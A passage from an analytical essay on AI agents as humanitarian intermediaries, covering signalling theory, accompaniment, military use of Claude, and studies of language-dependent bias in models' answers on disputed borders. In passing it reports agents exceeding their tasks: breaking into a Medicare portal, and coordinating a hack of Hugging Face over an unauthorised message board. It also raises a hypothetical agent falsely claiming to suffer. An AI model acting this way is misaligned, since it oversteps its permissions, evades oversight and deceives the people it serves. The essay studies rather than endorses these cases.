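Accepting danger is a weaker signal, since a spy can be harmed as easily as a nurse. Danger deters people who mainly want a salary or an interesting career, but a dedicated partisan may accept more of it than a relief worker would. The medical staff in Pictet's example who spied for the resistance were brave, and the occupier had good reason to worry about them.

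Danger separates honest visitors from spies much better if spies face more of it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that detention would be a loss of 100 to either visitor and that getting into the valley is worth 20. If the armed group detains 5 per cent of honest visitors and 40 per cent of spies, the expected loss is 5 for the nurse and 40 for the spy. She comes and he stays away, so the group learns something from her arrival. If the group instead detains 30 per cent of honest visitors, her expected loss rises to 30 and she stays away too. If the spy's employers pay him an extra 50, he comes in either case. When an authority arrests aid workers almost at random and its enemy pays spies well, most of its visitors may be spies.

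Facing danger is also better evidence of a person's motives when they chose it. A foreign doctor who flies into a war has chosen the danger, but a local driver would face much of it whether or not he worked for an aid agency. His presence is therefore poor evidence of his motives, even though he may be in more danger than the doctor.

A speaker's willingness to take risks is a reason to think that he believes what he says, but he may still be mistaken. The anthropologist Didier Fassin begins *Noli Me Tangere*, an essay on what he calls the moral untouchability of humanitarianism, by defining *parrhesia*, a Greek term for telling the truth at great personal risk. He also observes that aid workers largely decide which questions about their work are relevant and what others may legitimately say about it. Admiration for their courage probably makes them harder to criticise.

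### What unarmed bodyguards rely on

Peace Brigades International, founded in 1981, sends unarmed foreign volunteers to accompany local activists who have received death threats. In Guatemala in 1985, two leaders of the Mutual Support Group, an association of relatives of people who had disappeared, were murdered. Volunteers then began staying with the remaining leaders around the clock, and those they accompanied survived. The killers may have had other reasons to stop, so this suggests but does not prove that the volunteers' presence protected the leaders.

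Liam Mahony and Luis Enrique Eguren, who had both worked for the organisation, studied its record in *Unarmed Bodyguards* (1997). They explain accompaniment mainly as deterrence. An officer who orders an attack on a foreign witness, or in front of one, can expect protests from embassies and letters from abroad, and his government may lose foreign aid. This works if the officer's superiors care about such reactions and control the men with guns. It can work even if the attackers dislike the volunteer or doubt her sincerity.

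One incident in El Salvador did involve a strong signal. In November 1989 the security forces detained two of the volunteers, Karen Ridd from Canada and Marcela Rodríguez from Colombia. Canadian diplomats obtained Ridd's release, but she refused to leave without Rodríguez and went back inside. The guards eventually freed both women. Ridd's return meets Spence's test, because someone only pretending to care about Rodríguez would have left. It was evidence of her loyalty to a colleague, but not of her neutrality in the civil war. Pressure from abroad may well have influenced the guards more than her return did.

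An AI agent could do part of an accompanying volunteer's work. It could record a threat through an activist's phone, store the recording in another country and alert a hundred organisations within minutes, and the prospect of exposure might deter an attacker. But accompaniment works partly because governments react more strongly to an attack on a Canadian volunteer than to one on a Guatemalan activist. An agent has no nationality, so no ambassador would protest strongly if an attacker broke the phone.

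### What an AI agent can show instead

Most of what an AI agent does uses almost no resources, so it is a poor signal of commitment. A delegate who waits at a checkpoint for six hours gives up a day she could have spent elsewhere, whereas an agent that patiently exchanges messages with a commander for six hours uses only a little computing time.

People may nevertheless see a sacrifice where there is none. An engineer once showed an American military audience a robot, built like a stick insect, that cleared mines by stepping on them. It lost one leg after another and kept going until it was dragging itself along on the last one. The colonel in charge stopped the test because he found it inhumane. An AI agent might win similar sympathy by describing a strike on its data centre as something it had suffered. This would be a deception, and an aid agency should not allow its agent to do it.

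The costs that can carry information are those of the developer and the deployer. The developer in the earlier example earns $2 million a year in the valley and could make another $10 million by spying on the armed group. Suppose the group admits only agents whose developers pay $500,000 for an outside inspector to examine the agent's instructions and records. An honest developer still makes $1.5 million. A dishonest one, with a 90 per cent chance that the inspector catches it before it earns anything, can expect

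0.10 × $12 million − $0.5 million = $0.7 million

The developer would also agree to the inspection, so agreeing is no signal, although passing is some evidence. If being caught would also lose the developer $10 million of business elsewhere, its expected result falls to a loss of $8.3 million and it stays away. The commander can then learn something from a developer's willingness to be inspected that he could not learn from its courtesy.

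Accepting danger voluntarily is therefore only limited evidence about a helper. It makes it less likely that the helper is merely after money, and it is stronger evidence where the authority punishes spies accurately, but it is weak evidence of which side the helper favours. An AI agent cannot offer even this evidence. However, a commander most needs to know who controls the agent and what they have told it to do, and he could not have learned that from a risk to the agent either.

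### Kahn's paradox of riskless warfare

The claim about duty is most developed in the ethics of killing. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over its treatment of Kosovo's Albanians. Kaempf's *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War* describes this as the first American war without an American combat death. Paul Kahn's *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002) argues that such wars come up against the limits of the traditional justification of combat.

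Kahn's argument starts from the fact that most soldiers have done nothing to deserve death. They fight because their government has ordered them to, and they are not to blame for the war. They are permitted to kill each other because each is acting in self-defence against the other. If one side can kill from beyond the enemy's reach, its soldiers are no longer defending themselves, and the people they kill are no more of a threat to them than civilians are. An army has good reason to protect its own soldiers, but if it protects them completely, it loses its justification for killing the enemy's. Kahn concludes that without mutual risk, warfare must become policing, which would require different rules on when to use force and different institutions to control that decision.

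Kaempf accepts that danger has hardly ever been perfectly equal, and that every army tries to make it unequal. He thinks the justification still holds as long as both sides face real danger overall. He also claims that the law of war rests on mutual risk, which is doubtful, since soldiers may lawfully attack enemy soldiers who are asleep or far from the front. The moral argument also has a difficulty. A marksman who shoots a gunman to save a village seems justified even if the gunman could never have reached him, because people may defend others as well as themselves. Kahn can reply that this is closer to policing, since the gunman is about to do wrong. But then the gunman's conduct justifies the shot, whether or not the marksman is in danger.

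### Brand's argument from reciprocity

In *Why reciprocity prohibits autonomous weapons systems in war*, Brand (2023) also appeals to reciprocity but means something else by it. Autonomous weapons find and attack targets without meaningful human oversight. Earlier critics, such as Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow, objected that machines cannot recognise the humanity of the people they target. Brand considers this objection too weak to support a permanent ban, because future machines might gain that ability, and one-sided, because it considers only how the weapon sees the target.

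His own argument draws on the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. The laws of war require combatants to respect people as ends in themselves, and a moral duty of this kind must bind everyone equally. A civilian can demand that a soldier spare her, but she must accept that he could demand the same of her if their roles were reversed. This reversal only makes sense if the two are the same kind of being in the relevant respects. A machine will never be the same kind of being as a human in those respects, above all because mortality does not concern it as it concerns humans. It therefore cannot be bound by the shared duty, however capable it becomes.

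This version has the advantage over Kahn's that Brand needs no rule about how much danger is enough, because a pilot who is safe at 5,000 metres is still mortal and could one day be the civilian on the ground. But he has to explain why sharing a duty requires mortality, when understanding what death means to humans might seem enough. Other critics object that, by his reasoning, cruise missiles and long-range artillery would also be wrong. Brand replies that banning those would not make war much deadlier, citing a study that attributes lower casualties mostly to better health care and smaller-scale fighting. Another objection is that autonomous weapons might reduce deaths. He answers that most unlawful deaths result from military strategy, which armies can change without such weapons. He admits to some sympathy with the other side, since each machine that replaces a combatant saves a human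 life.

### From killing to helping

A soldier needs a special justification for killing because killing is otherwise wrong. Giving someone food or directions to a clinic needs no such justification, so it is permissible even when the helper is in no danger. According to Kaempf, more NGO workers than American soldiers were killed between the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The danger did not give those workers a right to kill, and their help would have been permissible without it. Diplomats, likewise, often negotiate ceasefires from hotels in peaceful cities, and nobody thinks their safety alone makes their work improper.

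Carnegie Council's *Willing to Kill But Not to Die?* states a broader view, that nobody can meaningfully protect human rights without accepting risk. It concerns the American use of force, and its best argument is that a country that can use force with impunity may do so more often and less carefully. This partly applies to AI agents. An aid agency might send one to a town that needs surgeons because the agent is cheap and no staff would risk being killed. But the remedy is to ask whether the town needs surgeons, and putting somebody in danger to make the decision more serious would not help.

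Some humanitarian work does endanger other people, and the military argument applies better there. *Risk Taking and Force Protection* (Luban, 2011) discusses the philosopher Michael Walzer's case of a soldier who takes extra risk to spare civilians. While clearing a village, for example, he might shout into a cellar before throwing in a grenade, which warns any family inside but also any enemy. He owes civilians this because his grenade endangers them. An AI agent also endangers others when it sends a driver down a particular road or advises a family to flee tonight. It has no safety to give up, so it cannot take over any of their risk, but its deployer can pay for a longer route, wait a day or send no one.

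Even if Brand is right that an AI agent cannot share duties with humans, that does not rule out people receiving help through one, any more than through a water pump. The duties belong to the people who deploy it. But Brand also thinks that people at war owe each other reasons, and a mother whom an agency removes from a food list could argue that she is owed reasons too. She can reasonably demand an explanation from somebody who can imagine being in her place and who can correct the mistake. This problem is much smaller for an agent that only answers questions than for one that decides who goes without aid.

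### Whose lives the risk concerns

On 28 March 2003, eight days into the invasion of Iraq, the board of MSF met in Paris to debate its team in Baghdad while American aircraft were bombing the city. In *Humanitarianism as a Politics of Life*, Fassin contrasts the lives MSF wanted to save with the lives it was prepared to risk to save them, and argues that the debate avoided a radical inequality between the two. The volunteers had chosen to be in Baghdad and MSF could take them home, while the Iraqis they had come to help had made no such choice. Days later, the Iraqi authorities detained two of the volunteers for more than a week. The danger to the volunteers was real, but it did not put them in the same position as their patients.

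This weakens the idea that sharing danger makes helper and helped equals. Agencies have often evacuated foreign staff and left local colleagues behind, and MSF has called some of its own distinctions between the two groups discriminatory. Unarmed accompaniment even depends on this inequality. If aid workers' exposure to danger did not make them equal to the people they helped, an AI agent that removes the exposure does not destroy an equality. But Fassin's argument can also count against AI agents, because an organisation that sends doctors where it is safe and software everywhere else is also ranking lives, and the people who get the software may notice this.

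A rescuer's danger does not in itself help the person rescued. A vaccine protects a child equally well whether or not the nurse was under fire. People under siege may value company and the knowledge that an outsider has chosen to stay with them, and an AI agent cannot honestly offer that. But even then they value the company, not the danger, and would presumably prefer the visitor to be safe too. In *Moral Predators* (2010), a defence of military drones, the philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that it is wrong to order people to take potentially lethal risks that are unnecessary for a just purpose. This principle is controversial for drones because of the harm they do to people on the ground, but it is much easier to accept for someone handing out information about clinics.

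An AI agent's physical safety is a rather weak reason to prefer it where people would do the job noticeably better. Suppose five people could go to a besieged town to tell families which roads and clinics are open, and would save 20 lives. If each has a 1 in 50 chance of dying, the expected number of deaths among them is 0.1. Counting lives alone, an agent doing the same work by phone is better only if it would save more than 19.9 lives. If each person's chance of dying is 1 in 5, the agent has to save more than 19. The case for using an agent is far stronger where the danger is so great that sending anyone would be wrong, or where the authority admits nobody. The alternative is then no help at all, so an agent that saved three people would be worth having, provided that using it did not endanger the people holding the phones.

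Little therefore remains of a general duty to share danger. Those who endanger others should reduce that danger, even if they must make some sacrifice to do so, and those who decide who gets help should be able to answer for their decisions, but neither duty requires a helper to risk death.

### Who can bear the blame

Someone has to answer for the mistakes. Toni Erskine, a scholar of international relations, distinguishes moral agents, who can have duties and deserve blame, from moral patients, to whom others owe moral concern. Most adults are both, while a baby is only a patient. An organisation such as MSF is only an agent, because it can deliberate, examine its own reasons and act on its decisions, but feels no pain.

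Her account implies that responsibility does not require a body. Nobody can injure or kill MSF as an organization, yet people sensibly blame it for bad decisions. AI systems fail her test for a different reason. She argues that a machine could be a moral agent only if it could evaluate and revise the programming that guides it and act on its own reasons. She wrote in 2024 that no existing system could do this. AI agents have become much more independent since then, but this kind of independence does not meet her test. Going beyond its task, as the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal did, does not show that an agent has examined its reasons and could have rejected them.

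Erskine also doubts that a machine that did qualify would fit easily into human ethics. It might be admirably impartial because it hated nobody, but it would also lack fellow feeling. Since it could not suffer, it would gain nothing from an enemy's restraint. It would therefore have no selfish reason to show restraint in return, and the humanitarian bargain relies on such reasons.

Her more immediate worry is that people already treat machines as moral agents. They tend to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it, and then to feel less responsible for what follows. An aid official who lets an AI agent choose a convoy's route may come to think of the choice as the agent's. In Erskine's view, the official's responsibility is undiminished because the agent cannot share it. It even grows, because the tool lets him find out and foresee more than he could alone. Once an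 agent reads every field report, the aid agency can hardly use lack of time as an excuse for missing the one that mentioned mines on the road.

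## One model serving every side at once

The ICRC asks permission before it enters a territory, so the minister and the rebel commander each learn in private talks what it proposes to do and can object before it begins.

People can start using a widely used AI model by opening a web page, without anyone first meeting the local authority. The authority can keep an aid agency out by not answering its letter, but to keep a model out it has to discover that people are using it and then block it.

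Even the developer may be unable to keep its model out of a country. Anthropic does not offer Claude in Iran, yet Siasat's *Iran used Claude to track US warships, plan Khamenei's funeral* describes Iranian state bodies reaching it through foreign phone numbers, servers abroad and virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide where a user is. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that used computers in the United States to relay requests from virologists in countries Anthropic does not serve. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 and helped take down the relay networks, but the operator had access again within days.

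Foreign radio is perhaps the nearest precedent. A station broadcasts across a front line without permission, and an authority that dislikes it has to jam the signal. This can help people whose rulers admit no aid agencies. But radio only sends information, while people also tell an AI agent where they are, whom they have lost and what they saw on the road. An aid agency negotiates with the authority over what its staff may ask and what they will do with the answers. If nobody has negotiated this for the agent, the authority has no promise to rely on.

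### The same models in armies and in civilian hands

The ICRC stays separate from military operations to protect its access, its staff and the trust of civilians. An AI agent has no staff in the field to protect, but it depends as much as an ICRC delegate does on what civilians are willing to tell it.

In the 2026 campaign against Iran, the American military used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by the data company Palantir that included Claude. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026) cites a Washington Post report, based on three people familiar with the programme, that the system produced hundreds of possible targets with coordinates before the attack and ranked them by importance. American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day. *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* (The Decoder) cites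 the Guardian as reporting that the system also recommended weapons and assessed the legal grounds for a strike.

The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment. There is now stronger evidence that the military used such models, but not of what they contributed. In June 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, gave a sworn statement in an environmental lawsuit against xAI. According to Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, he said that Grok was already in use in Maven, and that Maven had enabled American forces to fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours. The article also reports that Claude powered Maven first, and that the government acknowledged in March that it was still using Claude in the war. Stanley's statement, as quoted, credits Maven with the strikes but does not establish that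 Grok or Claude selected any particular target.

The developer may not know either. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said he did not know what role Claude had played in a strike that killed 120 children at an Iranian school. It may have played none. By contrast, the director of an aid agency accused of helping with such a strike could at least ask the delegates concerned.

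*Iran used Claude to target US Navy in Middle East, Anthropic says* (Ceder, 2026) describes how an Iran-linked user also used Claude to compile "targeting handbooks" on American naval forces from public information. The user collected ship and aircraft transponder codes, listed service members named in military photographs, and looked for weaknesses in shipboard systems. Anthropic banned the account and informed the authorities, but did not say whether Iran used any of this in a real operation. Ceder also mentions a Yemeni group that used Claude to develop targeting software for guided missiles. Anthropic describes hackers, probably working for Russia, who used Claude in operations against more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations.

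Civilians, such as an Iranian dissident who asks Claude for advice through a VPN, may be using the same model as the people who watch them. Anthropic banned 16 accounts run by two Iranian units that it linked to paramilitary security agencies. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. Claude refused requests to profile people directly, Siasat reports, but Anthropic conceded that Claude had not refused many requests to write the surveillance software. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports similar use by people linked to the governments of China and Mali.

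It is less certain that the different sides would be using the same weights. Anthropic names the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families in its report on misuse, but the accounts of Maven do not identify a version. Anthropic also says that its constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. The military version may have differed from the public one in its training, instructions or both. But a commander who has read that "Claude" helped plan air strikes is unlikely to ask which version it was.

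Serving both sides does not make a supplier neutral, because a company that knowingly helped two armies choose targets would be taking part in the war on both sides. Anthropic did not treat the two sides alike, since it had a contract with one belligerent and banned the other's accounts. It did show some independence when it refused to allow mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government ended its contracts as a result. But it objected only to particular uses, which left room for ordinary military work. An aid agency would also not be independent if a government could conscript it, and one of the Post's sources said that if Anthropic tried to cut off access, the administration could use its legal powers to keep the technology until it had a replacement.

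Soldiers and relief workers already drive the same make of truck, and nobody considers the relief workers partisan. An agency that wanted to use Claude could make the same argument about sharing a model, and it would be partly right. Two copies of a model share weights, but what a displaced woman tells the agency's copy does not reach the army's copy unless someone connects them. However, a truck manufacturer usually cannot listen to the passengers or change how every truck steers overnight, while an AI developer may be able to do the equivalent, depending on where the agency runs the model. The commander cannot check whether the developer is doing either. Iran justified strikes on data centres by alleging that they did military work, so an authority may act on suspicion alone.

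### A border question in two languages

A delegate can adapt her arguments to each listener. She might remind one officer that the enemy holds his men too, and speak to another about his religious duties. The talks are confidential, so neither officer hears what she told the other, but she still would not tell each of them that the same town belongs to his side.

An AI agent's answers are much easier to compare. Two officials can type the same question in two languages and put the screenshots side by side. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) made this comparison systematically, using BorderLines, a dataset of 251 disputed territories. The study asked language models which claimant each territory belonged to, using English and the claimants' languages (49 languages in all), and checked the answers against a record of who controlled it.

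Their measure of bias compares two percentages. C is how often the model names the controlling country when the question is in that country's language, and N is how often it does so in the other claimants' languages. The bias is

(C − N) / N

and it is zero if the language makes no difference. For GPT-4, in its version of March 2023, C was 76.9 and N was 63.2, so the bias was about 22 per cent. When the researchers instructed the model to answer "As a UN peacekeeper", the bias fell to about 10 per cent. When they told it to answer as a citizen of the country whose language they were using, it rose to about 34 per cent. In a further test, the model had to consider the religion and language of the territory's people before choosing.

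The table shows three of the disputes in detail that is lost in these averages. Each cell gives the answers in the two languages named at the top of its column.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Crimea (Russian / Ukrainian) | Taiwan (simplified / traditional Chinese) | Golan Heights (Arabic / Hebrew) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the likeliest claimant | Russia / Ukraine | Taiwan / Taiwan | Israel / Israel |
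| Answer as a UN peacekeeper | Ukraine / Ukraine | China / Taiwan | Syria / Israel |
| Answer as a citizen | Russia / Ukraine | China / Taiwan | Syria / Israel |
| Consider religion and language first | Ukraine / Russia | Taiwan / Taiwan | Syria / Israel |

The peacekeeper instruction removed the contradiction over Crimea but created new ones over Taiwan and the Golan Heights. An aid agency that tested its agent only on Crimea would have concluded that the instruction had solved the problem.

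The study is old by the standards of the field. The researchers told GPT-4 always to pick one claimant, which a delegate would refuse to do. They also counted naming the controlling country as correct. That is a reasonable way to test knowledge but a poor definition of neutrality, because a model could get a perfect score by awarding every territory to whoever holds it.

Newer models' answers still vary. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, put 24 political questions to nine models, the newest of which was GPT-5. The models took a side in almost every case. Asked in English who was justified in the dispute over the Aegean islands, all nine favoured Greece. The researchers then tried to shift the answers in several ways, such as supplying an argument for the other side. Changing the language worked best. When the two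 countries in a dispute spoke different languages, the models tended to favour the country whose language the question was in. Many of these questions listed the two countries as the possible answers, so the study probably overstates how often a model would take sides in an ordinary conversation.

The most likely explanation is the text models learn from. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan's sovereignty, notes that Chinese state media and censored social platforms heavily influence the Chinese-language material. A model trained on both Chinese and English text may therefore learn two accounts of the same dispute. *Same question, different history* (2026), a study of who gets credit for inventions, covers 21 disputes between claimants from different nations and, as a check, magnetic resonance imaging, which has several claimants but no national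 quarrel. If answers about that invention also changed with the language, national loyalties in the training text would be a less convincing explanation.

Developers can reduce the variation. *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025) tested a method in which the model looks up documents and weighs their opposing arguments before it answers. Compared with looking up documents alone, this raised GPT-4o's agreement with the country recorded as controlling the territory in BorderLines questions by 15 per cent in English, and its agreement across three languages by 19.6 per cent. But this study, too, treats the controlling country as the correct answer.

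### One answer or two

Suppose a Russian official and a Ukrainian official each ask an aid agency's agent, "Which country is Simferopol in?" Simferopol is the main city of Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014 and most governments regard as Ukrainian. GPT-4's first pair of answers, adapted to each language, would probably please both officials. But if they compared answers, each would learn that the agent had told his enemy the opposite, and would have reason to doubt what it had told him about convoys and prisoners.

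The agent could instead tell everyone the same thing, that Russia controls the city, Ukraine claims it, and the UN General Assembly affirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity in March 2014. This is accurate, but the officials may not accept it as neutral. The Russian may object to the mention of the UN vote, and the Ukrainian to the fact that it begins with Russian control. A narrower answer would be that the agency takes no position on who Crimea belongs to, and that anyone travelling there now has to deal with the Russian authorities. That gives a family looking for a relative most of what they need, and the agency can defend it to both officials.

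The case for a common answer becomes stronger as the number of conversations grows. With invented numbers, suppose that each conversation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the other side. A delegate who contradicts herself in ten conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of exposure. For an agent that does so in 10,000 conversations, the chance is

1 − 0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰

which is more than 99.99 per cent. Two-faced diplomacy is risky for a delegate, but for a popular AI agent it is almost certain to fail.

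The agent can word a common answer differently for each side, but the facts and promises should stay the same. It should use the listener's language and a suitable degree of formality, and it can choose examples the listener will recognise. A workable test is whether the agency could show each authority the answer it gave the other without having to explain itself. Names are difficult because they can also be claims. Eight of the nine models that Alali and colleagues tested accepted "the Persian Gulf" as the correct name for the water between Iran and Arabia, which many Arabs call the Arabian Gulf.

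An agent also needs a stable response when someone confronts it with a contradiction. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (2025) pointed out to two chatbots that their answers differed between languages, and neither responded in a way that would reassure a suspicious commander. Microsoft's Copilot admitted the inconsistency but corrected it differently in different exchanges. Google's Gemini defended the difference as legitimate in three cases, all in Japanese.

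### Differences in manner and values

A model's replies may be friendlier to one side even when the facts in them are the same. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, examined 309,815 conversations in which people gave Claude a subjective task, such as advising on a new job. The sample covered three models and 20 languages, with about 5,000 conversations for each combination. Claude itself labelled which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, appeared in each conversation. The researchers then reduced these values to four scales and controlled for the topic, the task and the values the user expressed.

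Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, often by affirming the user's ideas. It showed the most rigour in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. In Anthropic's example, two people ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality. Anthropic does not know what in its training data causes these differences. It also does not know how many of them are desirable, because languages have different conventions of politeness.

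This could matter considerably in a negotiation. If an Arabic-speaking commander and a Russian-speaking one each proposed a route for the same convoy, the agent might encourage the first and question the second closely. The second could reasonably complain of partiality, even if the agent had told both the same facts. But this example extrapolates from ordinary users. The four scales account for only 15 per cent of the variation in Claude's values, and an aid agency would give its agent much stricter instructions than the people in the sample did.

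A different study, Pourdavood's *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (2026), found that Claude's positions hardly change. Pourdavood had Claude Sonnet 4 answer 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes to matters such as religion, divorce and democracy, and compared the answers with those of 90 nations. Claude's answers correlated most closely with Germany's (0.86) and least with Libya's (0.28), and the United States ranked fourteenth. On most questions, Claude's answer fell outside the range of the national averages.

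Pourdavood also rewrote the questions as requests for advice that began "I'm writing to you from", followed by one of 12 countries. Claude adjusted its tone, but the effect on its positions was indistinguishable from zero. This is compatible with the research on borders, because Alali and colleagues changed the language of their questions, while Pourdavood changed the user's stated location, and because Anthropic has trained Claude towards particular values on moral questions. Claude may therefore give people in different countries much the same advice, from a point of view closer to Germany's than to Libya's.

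Averaging helps explain the finding that Claude goes beyond every nation. A single respondent often answers at the end of a scale, but a national average seldom falls there because it combines people who disagree. Plenty of Germans would presumably also answer that divorce is always justifiable. Pourdavood chose questions on which nations differ most, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

The simplest remedy is for a humanitarian agent to keep such opinions out of its work, as Pictet's ideological neutrality requires. An agent that arranges medical evacuations doesn't need a view on divorce. This restraint will not remove the problem entirely, because Claude's values may also affect whom it believes or what it treats as an emergency. The ICRC also has its own culture, as critics of its all-Swiss Assembly point out.

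### Rules from Beijing and Washington

An authority may also demand particular answers by law. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require services for the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit them from producing content that incites separatism or undermines national unity. A model can only partly avoid these demands by refusing to answer. Under a technical standard issued in 2024, developers must test it on at least 500 questions that it should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 per cent of them, but it must also answer at least 95 per cent of another set, on subjects that include China's political system and history.

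In the United States, an executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI" principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers of these models may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into the answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Guidance issued in December 2025 told agencies how to write these requirements into their contracts. A supplier that breaks the terms and does not correct the fault may have to pay for the model's removal.

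A developer could train one model to tell anyone who asks that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. That would suit the Chinese regulator, but an American official could reasonably call it a built-in ideological judgement and refuse to buy the model. If the developer instead trained the model to call Taiwan an independent country, it could not lawfully serve the Chinese public. A neutral description of the competing claims might satisfy the American official, but the Chinese regulator could still reject it.

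The two sets of rules do not strictly contradict each other, because one covers the public in mainland China and the other covers American federal purchases. A developer can comply with both by giving copies of the same model different instructions, or by training separate models. But then the two sides no longer get the same answers, which is what would make the model credible to both. The developer can also stay out of one market, but then it no longer officially serves both sides.

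A government's influence on a model may also persist when the model is used abroad. On all five questions about China that Alali and colleagues asked in English, the Chinese model DeepSeek gave answers that favored Beijing's side, while GPT-5's answers favored the opposite side. The law could explain this difference, but so could the training text or the developer's own choices. Whatever the cause, an aid agency that adopted either model for work in a dispute involving China would have to explain its choice.

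The ICRC did not at first intend to work on the battlefield. It says national societies in countries at war asked it to send relief workers whom all parties could accept, because people saw the societies as too close to their own governments. Separate national versions of an AI model would be in much the same position. Each might have its own government's approval but be useless for talking to the enemy. The US order's "neutrality" does not solve this problem, because US government buyers judge what counts as neutral, and the US may be a party to the war.

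### Aid workers on all sides at once

A defender of AI agents can answer that the ICRC also works on every side at once. It is one organisation, and its staff of more than 150 nationalities follow the same principles. In the Congo, it could move disarmed soldiers from Goma to Kinshasa because it was talking to both parties. Working on all sides is therefore no objection to an AI agent, and a neutral intermediary could hardly work any other way.

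AI agents and human delegates differ in degree when it comes to consistency. Delegates' remarks also leak, and two delegates may describe the same policy differently, but an AI agent has far more conversations that people can copy. Aid agencies also face pressure from incompatible laws, because they work under governments that disagree about borders and about who is a terrorist. They can usually keep quiet about such questions because their job is to provide food or medicine. This is harder for a general-purpose chatbot, which is built to answer questions, but an agent that deals only with clinics and convoys would be nearly as free to keep quiet as a delegate.

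The ICRC differs more sharply from these models on consent and military use. It does not help one army find targets while it negotiates with the other, and it does not begin work in a territory and wait to see whether anyone objects. But both differences depend on how companies have sold and deployed the models. An aid agency could seek permission from each authority before offering an agent to people in its territory, although those people could still use other versions of the model on the same phones.

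The agent has one clear advantage over human delegates, which is that an agency can test its consistency before any commander uses it. The agency can ask the agent the same thousand questions in every language of a conflict and show both sides the results. The ICRC cannot rehearse every conversation its delegates will have, and it learns of most inconsistencies after someone complains.

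## How one error repeats across millions of conversations

An AI agent can give both sides of a war the same answer in every language and still be wrong. If an ICRC delegate misreads a map and tells a family that the north road is free of mines, she endangers only that family and perhaps a few others, because her colleague in the next town will probably read the map correctly. An AI agent that makes the same mistake may repeat it to every family that asks, on both sides of the front line, until somebody notices the error.

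### Why copies of a model err together

All copies of a model have the same weights, so they share any misunderstanding from training. If the model learned that a ceasefire line follows a river when the line actually follows the ridge above, each copy will put the same villages on the wrong side. An agency that asks another copy to check the answer will probably get the same mistake.

Copies of a model do not behave identically, because people phrase their questions differently, the copies may have different documents to work from, and most services add some randomness to the choice of words. But the randomness may do little to vary the answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on computer code, which found that a model's programs varied less than the programs it had learned from. Neither adding randomness nor rewording the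 request solved this.

Copies usually share instructions too. The organisation that deploys an agent normally writes a system prompt, a text that every copy receives before a conversation begins. If an aid agency used this prompt to instruct the agent to call the government's forces "the authorities", the agent would slight the rebels in every conversation, even if the model were otherwise unbiased.

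When a developer updates a model, every copy can change within a day or two, unless the developer releases the update in stages. An aid agency that adopts a new policy has to retrain its staff over weeks or months. Meanwhile, some staff still work the old way, so their colleagues can see which way causes trouble. After a simultaneous update, users no longer have the old version to compare with.

Agents that exchange messages may also draw one another into misconduct. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI models, examines how OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate their hack of Hugging Face over several days.

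### One policy for everyone who asks

In Claude's constitution, Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and look for the best response to all of them. So many people with different intentions write to Claude that its decisions are "more like *policies* than individual choices". Anthropic wants Claude to refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to harm people, but to fulfill other requests even if most senders have bad intentions, because they could do little damage.

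Suppose someone asks an aid agency's agent whether soldiers are still guarding the bridge. The question may come from a mother who wants to take her children across, or from a scout who wants to attack the soldiers. A delegate at a food distribution can see the children and judge accordingly. The agent may have only the words, in which case it has to treat the mother and the scout alike. If the delegate is wrong, she has misjudged one person, but the agent's mistake is a bad rule that will either leave every such mother without an answer or help every such scout.

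Anthropic also discusses what Claude should do if it finds evidence of a massive fraud during a task. It urges caution partly because Claude works at such a scale that its errors can "compound or be duplicated across conversations", which may make them harder to correct. It therefore generally wants Claude to raise concerns or decline to continue rather than take drastic action on its own.

The same reasoning applies to an agent that reads field reports and finds signs that a commander is stealing food. If it tends to accuse people on thin evidence, it will do so in every district with similar reports, and the agency could lose access to all of those districts in one week. Anthropic was not writing about war, but its advice fits the ICRC's practice of raising violations in confidence first.

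### A thousand errors or a million

Suppose an agent handles a million cases and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting each one wrong. If the errors are independent, the expected number is

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000

and the standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from this, is

√(1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 32

The agency can therefore expect between 900 and 1,100 errors. If the errors are fully correlated, the agent usually makes none, but one time in a thousand it gets all million cases wrong. The expected number of errors is still 1,000, but the standard deviation is about 31,600.

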